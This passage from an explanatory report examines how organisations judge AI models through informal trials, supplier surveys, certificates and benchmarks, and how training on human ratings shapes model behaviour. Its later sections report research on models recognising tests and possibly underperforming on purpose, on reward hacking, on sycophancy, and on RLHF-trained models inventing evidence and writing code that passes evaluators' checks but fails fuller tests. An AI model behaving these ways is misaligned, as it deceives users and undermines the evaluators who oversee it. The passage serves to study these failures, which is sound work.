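van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 of them in 2025, in fields including health care, law and education. Twelve began with "vibe checks", which means trying the model informally and seeing how the answers feel. None ran a full suite of standard benchmarks on their product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the purpose. Most did not stop at vibe checks, however. Seventeen collected feedback from users and fifteen worked with experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers.

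User feedback can also be misleading. One interviewee, who worked on voice systems for cars, described tests in which the model did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, while the user was delighted and thought the system had done what they wanted.

Even Microsoft, with its great technical resources, tests largely by hand. In a study cited by van der Maden and colleagues, its teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual tests, and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their AI features.

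A buyer who informally tests models on the company's own tasks may learn something that a public ranking missed. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82% had tested models informally. When asked what they looked for, 92% chose correctness and 59% clarity. The paper also reports an experiment on coding problems, in which a language model judged answers from the viewpoint of a simulated beginner. One of two competing models won 3% of the comparisons on the original problems, 6% when the problems were neutrally reworded, and 77% when they were rewritten as a beginner might pose them. No human beginners took part in the experiment.

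A vibe check uses too few questions to catch uncommon errors reliably. If a model makes a serious error in 5% of answers, a buyer who tries 30 questions will see no serious errors about 21% of the time, even if they would recognise every one. Buyers who cite "accuracy" in a survey are therefore probably relying on a mixture of real testing and impression, and no survey shows the proportions.

### Why do companies prefer established suppliers?

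*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. In the survey, 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models.

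Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, reached the opposite ranking a month earlier. According to VentureBeat, Menlo found that 40% of companies' spending went to Anthropic and 27% to OpenAI. In each survey, the company that the investor had backed came first. Neither firm necessarily distorted its results. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding start-ups, which spend heavily on Anthropic's models, and did not sample companies at random. But neither set of shares is reliable proof of what buyers value.

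In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers' products where these existed, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Only trust relates to perceived alignment, and the published results don't show how many companies named each reason. That trust may be partly justified. A company that has stored its email with Microsoft for ten years has good evidence of how Microsoft looks after data, but much less evidence of how often Microsoft's AI assistant is wrong.

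Microsoft benefits most from this preference. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, more than 90% of the companies paid for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software. Morning Consult found in a broader sample that 73% of the largest companies had approved or were using Microsoft Copilot, compared with 44% for ChatGPT Enterprise and 20% for Claude, Anthropic's model.

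Buyers may approve of an established product without having compared it with anything else. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which software developers said how likely they were to recommend Microsoft's Copilot. Its score fell by 48 points after the same developers tried Cursor, a rival coding tool in which Andreessen Horowitz has also invested. They had rated Copilot higher partly because they didn't know the alternative. Some OpenAI customers kept older models because they had adopted them early and the models still "work well enough". Convenience explains that choice at least as well as trust does.

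### Do decision-makers trust the wrong kind of AI?

A much-quoted survey suggests that business leaders' trust in AI depends on how it appears. SAS, which sells analytics and AI software, commissioned the research firm IDC to survey 2,375 IT professionals and business leaders worldwide for SAS and IDC's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025). According to SAS's press release, *Study*, 48% reported "complete trust" in generative AI, but only 18% said the same of traditional AI such as machine learning, the older technology behind credit scores and sales forecasts. IDC's analysts think people trust generative AI more because it seems human.

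IDC also scored each organisation on safeguards such as data governance and ways of explaining the AI's decisions. The report's headline claim is that respondents with weak safeguards trusted generative AI three times as much as machine learning. SAS repeated the figure on its blog as if it applied to all decision-makers. The report's charts, from which the shares below are calculated, show that this distinction makes little difference.

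| Organisation's safeguards | High trust in generative AI | High trust in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (80% of organisations) | 45% | 15% |
| Stronger (20% of organisations) | 40% | 10% |

The gap is about as large where safeguards are stronger, so careless governance doesn't seem to cause it. The 10% is approximate because it comes from a rounded figure of 2% of all respondents.

The survey can't show that trust in generative AI is too high. IDC's "Trustworthy AI Index" measures an organisation's policies and investments, not how often its AI is wrong, so the survey compares beliefs with safeguards and does not measure alignment. Respondents may also have had different tasks in mind. Someone could reasonably trust a chatbot completely to tidy up an email but have doubts about a program that decides who gets a loan. IDC did not vary how human the systems seemed, so its explanation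 is a guess, although it fits the experiments on fluent and confident answers.

The survey answers may also be unreliable. About a quarter of respondents had complete trust in "quantum AI", and 30% said they used it, although the report describes its real applications as rare and mostly confined to research laboratories. Some respondents were evidently expressing enthusiasm or did not know what the term meant. SAS also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells machine-learning and AI governance software, so it gains if companies conclude that they trust chatbots too much and govern them too little.

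### Is safety the reason companies choose Anthropic?

Anthropic has made safety part of its brand. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in order to sell shares to the public, describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". A buyer may learn something about a company's motives from its structure, but the structure does not measure what its models do.

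Some customers mention safety when they explain their choice. VentureBeat quotes Gunjan Patel, an engineering director at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, where 2,500 developers have access to Claude. Patel said that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs" and that its staff discussed security in every meeting. His account is first-hand evidence of how Anthropic behaves towards a customer, but it doesn't show how often Claude writes insecure code. GitLab, a software company, referred to a test of the model's conduct, saying that in its own evaluation Claude "stood out for its ability to mitigate distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". VentureBeat gives no scores for Claude or its rivals, so other buyers can't tell how large the difference was.

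Analysts also recommend Anthropic on safety grounds. In *AI Solution Report*, written for the research firm Gartner, Valdes, Batchu and Driver (2025) call Anthropic a top-tier supplier, "especially when AI safety is prioritized". They cite no safety measurement in the public summary, so an executive who reads only that summary learns about Anthropic's reputation but not whether it rests on good evidence.

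VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's safety work makes its models more predictable and that this explains the company's sales. Part of its evidence is that the *system card* for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, has 153 pages, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 has 60. A card's length is a poor cue to safety, but its contents are more useful. Anthropic reported how often attackers could make the model misbehave when they had up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported the result of single attempts.

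Buyers could easily misread those figures. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. A supplier that reported the 87% would look far worse than one that reported the 1%, even if their models were equally safe. The figure for repeated attempts is more useful to a buyer that expects persistent attackers, but only if the buyer notices what the figure measures.

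Coding performance explains Anthropic's growth at least as well as safety does. Menlo, cited by VentureBeat, estimated that Anthropic had 54% of the AI coding market and OpenAI had 21%. Executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues said they used Anthropic for software development and data analysis because its models had rapidly become more capable, and 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its most advanced models. In June 2026, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic's competitive position highly, citing a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. "Security and safety" narrowly came first in Menlo's 2024 survey, but Menlo also linked Anthropic's gains to companies that switched when its new model became the best available. The "security and safety" category covered both data protection and the model's behaviour, so it is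 unclear how many respondents cared about the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's growth slowed to 45% over the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that the company's models had become weaker relative to its rivals'. If so, a reputation for safety did not make up for weaker performance. But Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so the slowdown is only weak evidence of what customers value.

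Safety and performance may both matter to buyers, and for coding they overlap. A developer wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't report failed tests as passed, but might call this behavior safety, reliability or quality. Learning which one influences buyers requires comparing their choices between models that code equally well but differ in measured safety.

### What does a security certificate check?

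Buyers who care about security can ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant examines the supplier's *controls* (its rules and procedures for protecting customers' systems and data) against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. A Type 1 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, if a supplier promises to close the accounts of employees who leave, the accountant can compare a sample of former employees with the list of open accounts.

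ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, act on what it finds, and keep reviewing the results. An auditor from a certification body checks that it does so. The standard relates more directly to alignment than SOC 2 does, because the auditor can ask how the supplier tests its AI. But it sets no maximum hallucination rate or pass mark for honesty.

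Suppose a supplier's chatbot praises bad business plans. A SOC 2 auditor would have no reason to object, since the flattery exposes nobody's data. An ISO 42001 auditor might ask whether the supplier had identified flattery as a risk, made someone responsible for it and followed its own plan. The supplier could do all of this and still sell a chatbot that flatters. The same applies to a model that deceives its users. Security controls offer some protection against an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because an agent without access to the payroll can't change it. But they don't show how the agent will use the access it needs for its job.

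A certificate also applies to the organisation that holds it, and many suppliers build their products on another company's model. A start-up can have excellent controls over its own staff and servers but know little about how the model in its product was trained.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that American public agencies often rely on SOC 2 and ISO certificates as a shortcut for judging a supplier's basic practices. This is reasonable, but no comparable certificate exists for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular task, so agencies have to assess those in some other way. Kuehnert and colleagues did not test whether officials also take a security certificate as a sign that the model itself behaves well.

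### What do suppliers tell public buyers?

Public agencies have tried to fill this gap by asking suppliers directly. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from suppliers and agencies.

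Suppliers explained well what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results, although the form asked for them. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance without giving a number. Other suppliers gave figures that a buyer could hardly interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One supplier, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write reports, which doesn't show whether the reports were right. No supplier reported a test on publicly available data.

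The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, and some suppliers treated them as advertisements. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Others withheld information because competitors can use public records laws to obtain documents sent to government. Suppliers that used another company's model often didn't have the information themselves. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked the forms for completeness rather than accuracy.

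Officials differed in what they wanted to know. One cared only about whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked. Another always thought about training data, worried that the technology put women and people of colour at greater risk. Both suppliers and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. An agency that buys on reputation may therefore have wanted measurements but received none it could use. The forms still had some value, because a vague answer gave officials a reason to ask a better question. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining the forms with pilots, system tests and independent audits.

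Sometimes nobody evaluates the AI. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems bought from outside suppliers, draws on earlier research to describe how AI enters public bodies through donations, subscriptions and purchases too cheap to require a review. A supplier can also add AI features to software that an agency already uses. The agency then deploys AI without having weighed the supplier's reputation or its test results.

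## Would deployers decide better if they followed the measurements?

Public agencies that ask AI suppliers for test results often get none they can use. Even when a buyer gets good results, the published score is usually for a model, while the buyer will be using a product built around that model, with its own instructions, data and users. Vishwarupe and colleagues use this difference to make the strongest case for discounting published scores.

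### One model in two clinical products

They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model and S is the software around it, such as its standing instructions, memory, document search and interface. C is the setting, which covers who uses the system, for what tasks and under whose supervision. A typical benchmark runs M with a simple, fixed S and has no real C.

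Suppose two clinical products use the same model. The first passes a clinician's question straight to the model and shows its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If a clinician asks about a drug interaction and forgets to mention an allergy, only the second product is likely to bring it up. A benchmark of the model gives both products the same score, so a hospital can't use that score to tell which product is safer.

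This proves that a model's score doesn't determine how a product behaves, but the score may still be informative. How much the argument matters in practice depends on how much the software and the setting affect the product's behavior. If they made little difference, testing the model would be almost as good as testing the product.

### How much does the surrounding software matter?

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test of this. They put 15 medical, legal and technical questions to three models under four sets of instructions, which gave 180 transcripts. Two coders, who didn't know which instructions the model had received, scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check what it said. One set of instructions told the model to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways to verify the answer. The table compares the results under those instructions with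 those of a plain chatbot on the 12 questions that left out something important.

| Model | Plain chatbot | Instructed to help the user check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The instructions greatly improved Claude's score and left GPT-4o's average unchanged. Llama's score fell, but each figure is based on only 12 transcripts, so the drop could be chance. A company that developed its instructions on Claude and then switched to a cheaper model could lose the benefit without noticing. However, the coders judged how the answers were presented, not whether they were right or whether anyone would have checked them.

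A much larger experiment, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), suggests that software often matters less than this. It collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies of the model. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The formula B = f(M, S, C) therefore doesn't justify ignoring model tests altogether.

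However, the averages hide large differences between models, so they are of little help to a deployer, who uses a particular model. The third scaffold splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On the sycophancy test, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, which averages to a rise of only one point.

Some of that change in scores may come from the test rather than the models' behaviour. The third scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question on. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods. A buyer who compares one supplier's multiple-choice score with another's open-ended score could easily mistake an effect of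 the format for a difference in safety.

Neither experiment varied the setting. The best evidence on that comes from Epic's first sepsis model, whose accuracy varied widely between hospitals.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues also had two coders examine 16 well-known benchmarks for eight features of how people and AI systems work together. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing a source or admitting uncertainty. Only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the system reaches its answer.

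Deployers often rely on staff to catch errors. If two models are equally accurate but only one shows where its claims come from, a lawyer could check that one far more quickly, but both would score the same on these benchmarks.

Tests outside the audit may still measure such things. Most of the 16 audited benchmarks test knowledge, instruction-following or the quality of conversation, so they were never meant to cover safe use. Vals AI's test of legal research products, which was not in the audit, did grade the products' sources. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that they took their criteria from research on how people interact with computers, and that criteria from another field would have produced a different audit.

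### Do safety scores measure anything besides capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that general capability doesn't already explain. They combined the results of 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one score for each of 26 chat models. They checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

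Two common alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations with capability of 0.79 and 0.62. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so these alignment benchmarks looked much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice they called "safetywashing".

The finding should worry researchers more than buyers. A hospital that wants fewer wrong doses gains from a better model whether the improvement counts as capability or as safety. But a buyer may wrongly take a high score as evidence about failures that greater ability doesn't fix, such as a model making false statements despite having the correct information. In 2025, Ren and other researchers published MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy.

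Another weakness of Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench is that a buyer who follows their scores is still relying on impressions, though those of many people rather than one. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. In MT-Bench, a language model judges the answers, using criteria designed to match people's preferences.

### Models that recognise a test

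Anyone who relies on a test of a model's behavior assumes that the model would behave the same way in real use. That assumption is less secure if the model can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

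These results show what models can do when asked, but not that they notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another experiment, such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The paper also describes evidence that what a model learns about tests in training may make it behave more safely even if it never mentions being tested. Reading a model's stated reasoning may therefore not be enough to rule out that it behaves differently when tested.

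Evaluators already treat models' awareness of being tested as a practical problem. Researchers at OpenAI write that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Most of this evidence concerns a model's conduct and goals, not its accuracy. Recognising a law exam doesn't improve a model's legal knowledge, though Li and colleagues point out that the model might underperform on purpose or use information about the test to cheat. Relying on impressions doesn't avoid the problem, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test could do the same in a supplier's demonstration.

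### Which clinical score should a hospital follow?

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 31 AI models on 100 cases based on primary care doctors' real requests for specialist advice. Physicians, mostly specialists, had rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22% of cases.

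Other benchmarks only partly predicted these safety scores. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The safety scores did not correlate significantly with scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, although a hospital might well look at MedQA first. Many models now do so well on medical exams that their scores barely differ.

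If the scores follow a bell curve and a hospital compares two models at random, the one with the higher GPQA-Diamond score would also be the safer one about 71% of the time, and the one with the higher LMArena score about 72% of the time. So the public's votes predicted clinical safety about as well as a science test did. This is a reason not to dismiss impressions altogether, at least when they come from thousands of people. Ren and colleagues found that the votes track general capability, which may be the main reason they predict safety. A single buyer's reaction to a demonstration would surely be a less reliable guide.

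Clinical tests can also seem to contradict each other. In a 2026 version of their study, Wu and colleagues found that clinical tools that search medical sources before answering outperformed general-purpose models. OpenEvidence, a product for doctors, ranked first in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). But *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general-purpose models consistently beat specialised medical ones. These findings may be compatible, because *LiveMedBench* compared models, while Wu and colleagues compared whole products with their own search systems. In the terms of B = f(M, S, C), a specialised S may be a good investment even if a specialised M is not. A hospital that asked only whether "medical AI" beats "general AI" would be misled by one of the two studies.

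The buyer also needs to know who graded the answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges showed almost no agreement on scores, though each was consistent with itself. Wu and colleagues also used AI to grade answers, but they checked it against three physicians and found that it agreed with them about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. Without such a check, an AI grader's scores may be precise but mean very little.

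### Why a flawed test can still beat an impression

Most of these objections apply even more strongly to a sales demonstration. A demonstration also shows the product in one configuration and in a setting the supplier chose, but it covers far fewer questions and nobody counts the errors. No study seems to have compared the results of buyers who followed tests with those of buyers who followed impressions, so the case for tests rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

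A test can be badly wrong and still lead to the right choice. The invented products A and B from earlier have real error rates of 6% and 3%, although buyers think A is safer. Suppose a published test with unusually easy questions finds half the true rates, 3% for A and 1.5% for B. A buyer who follows the test still picks B, the safer product. But a hospital that had only A on offer and tolerated errors in at most 3.5% of uses would accept A based on the same test, and get about 1.7 times as many errors as its limit allowed.

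Flawed scores are therefore better for ranking products than for deciding whether any of them is safe enough. Even the ranking is reliable only if the test overstates every product's safety by about the same amount. Gringras's sycophancy results show that this condition can fail, since the same scaffold raised one model's score and lowered another's.

Large differences are more likely to remain despite such distortions. On 30 of the cases in the 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, the best AI model scored 9.7 points higher on safety than ten physicians who could search the internet but not use AI. The physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. A hospital that picked a model at random could have ended up with one of the weakest, and the test results would have helped it avoid those. The test could not reliably distinguish the top five models by how often they made severe errors,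 so a hospital loses little by choosing among them based on price or its doctors' preference.

A test can also include a comparison that personal experience usually lacks. In the 2026 version, a "do nothing" option produced more potential harm than any AI system tested. A doctor who has seen a tool make three bad mistakes may want to abandon it, but can't tell from those mistakes whether patients would be better off without it.

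### How far does local evaluation solve the problem?

A hospital that tests a product on its own cases examines the software it will use, in a setting close to its own. This answers much of Vishwarupe and colleagues' objection. Suppliers also have more difficulty preparing for the test, because the cases aren't public.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated that second advantage. They published 30% of their cases, then built two systems to exploit the published answers. Both did almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the real products showed this pattern, but a buyer with only public scores could not have ruled it out.

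Cases from real work are also less likely to look like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI replays real ChatGPT conversations with a new model. OpenAI cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. In these replays, the model showed signs of taking the conversation for a test about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

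The replays also predicted behaviour better than a standard set of difficult prompts. When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. The difficult prompts did so in 7, about what would be expected by chance. A law firm could replay questions from finished matters on a smaller scale. Williams and colleagues found that even public chat logs gave useful, though weaker, predictions.

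On average, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently than they do in use. OpenAI made these errors with more than a million conversations, so a hospital with a few hundred cases should be cautious about its own results.

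Local evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that clicks, speed and completed tasks show whether a system serves the deployer's goals, not whether its users can tell when it is wrong. For example, a hospital could time how quickly doctors finish their notes without finding out what the notes leave out.

### When does experience reveal what tests miss?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in automated tests and that the few users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, had said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, began withdrawing it three days later, and concluded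 that it should have given the testers' judgement more weight.

The experts had an advantage because none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release tracked sycophancy. A test finds only the kinds of failure it was designed to find, while a person can notice that something is wrong before anyone has a name for it. But experience can also mislead, as it did when ordinary users approved of the sycophantic model. Flattery is pleasant, so the people it affects are badly placed to report it as a fault. The expert testers knew how the model was supposed to behave and were looking for departures from that behavior.

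One case doesn't show how reliable such feelings are. OpenAI had reason to write about the time its testers were right, and it doesn't report how often they had doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. A hunch like this may be most useful as a reason to run another test.

Experience is also valuable when users find out what happened next. A nurse who sees which patients deteriorate can learn which cases a warning system misses. A manager who sees only a demonstration doesn't get this feedback, and neither does a doctor who signs AI-drafted notes without comparing them with a recording of the visit.

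One person can use a system for a long time without seeing a rare failure. The number of replies a user needs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once is about three divided by the failure's rate. For calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, that is about 8,500 replies. A clinician who received 20 replies a day from a system with a failure that rare would need more than a year to receive that many, while a hospital with 100 such clinicians would need just over four days. But the hospital would learn of the failure only if the clinicians recognised and reported it and someone collected the reports, which would amount to measuring it.

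Using a system more doesn't help people notice omissions, such as a failure to recommend a vital test. Omissions made up 77% of the severe errors in the 2025 study by Wu and colleagues. To find them, someone has to compare the answer with what it should have contained, as the specialists in that study did.

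## What happens when models are trained on people's impressions?

AI companies train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, so a cue that sways the raters can change how a model behaves. Most of the evidence for this concerns wrong answers and sycophancy.

### How ratings become behaviour

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The company then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

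The reward model learns whatever drives the raters' choices, and they can reward correctness only when they recognise it. As a simplification, suppose that it scores answers as

reward = a·(correctness) + b·(persuasiveness)

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, persuasiveness runs from 0 to 1, and a and b are weights learned from the raters' choices. In this invented example, the right answer sounds hesitant and the wrong one sounds sure.

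| | Correctness | Persuasiveness | Reward if a = 2, b = 1 | Reward if a = 1, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but hesitant | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Wrong but confident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

With the second pair of weights, the wrong answer scores 0.4 higher. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such scores into choices, this means that raters prefer the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Training can amplify this mild preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised form of training that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β·reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A higher β means that training favours high-reward answers more strongly. If the model gave the wrong answer 30% of the time before training, it would give it 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5.

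Training on hard questions can make wrong answers more convincing, even if raters give correctness much more weight than persuasiveness (a much larger than b). When a question is too hard for the model, correctness stays at 0 whatever it writes, so only more persuasive writing can raise the reward.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for sycophancy. Training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs only if agreement goes together with high reward among the answers the model already gives. Under light training, this means that answers that agree get higher rewards on average than answers that correct the user. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if agreeing answers get lower rewards on average. The effect is small if the model almost always gave the correct answer before training. In the example above, a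 model that started out giving the wrong answer 1% of the time would give it only 7% of the time at β = 5.

Hiring more raters doesn't remove a bias that they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters work under the same conditions, which may push their judgements in the same direction. A company that checks quality by seeing whether raters agree would not notice this shared bias.

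### More convincing wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on human evaluators. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could run it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

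The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on votes from Chatbot Arena and once on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
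|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of more answers after training, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in approval. Evaluators didn't become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both times and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

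The trained question-answering models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the checks people were likely to try. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

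This is an early result from small models far weaker than today's, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. The passages were also about 5,000 tokens long, more than most people can read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. A lawyer who had an afternoon to check a source would presumably do better, though many people who use AI at work are also short of time.

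In later experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this bias predicted which way training would change the model's behaviour.

### Do people prefer a model that flatters them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 Americans that compared replies that took the user's side with replies that did not. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

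Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, and after the live chat their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. The same chat left them about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to make amends. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after critical ones. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

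The comparison may exaggerate how much people like flattery. The other chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, the study's preprint). Participants may have been avoiding a scolding more than seeking praise. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

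In a newer experiment, the researchers Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that agreed with the user, one that challenged the user, and a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about people's taste for agreeable AI. People liked the agreeing chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The default model had much the same effects as the agreeing one, and Lee concludes that popular chatbots already side with their users. Another possible explanation is that people dislike being challenged but don't particularly enjoy agreement.

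Cheng and colleagues give more direct evidence that chatbots side with users. They tested 11 models, which newer ones have since replaced. On everyday requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in about 87% of cases, compared with 39% for human advisers. (The paper calls this "48% higher", but its charts show a gap of 48 percentage points.) On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

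The 87% figure excludes answers that took no explicit side, which were more than two-thirds of a typical model's answers. Reddit users had voted against every poster in the sample, so any disagreement with Reddit counted as sycophancy, even if the model would have been just as likely to err against the poster. The study also didn't examine how the companies had trained these models, so it shows that raters have a preference that training could amplify, but not that training on ratings produced the behaviour.

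### Does warmth make models less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested warmth, a trait that many companies deliberately build into chatbots. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same, then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

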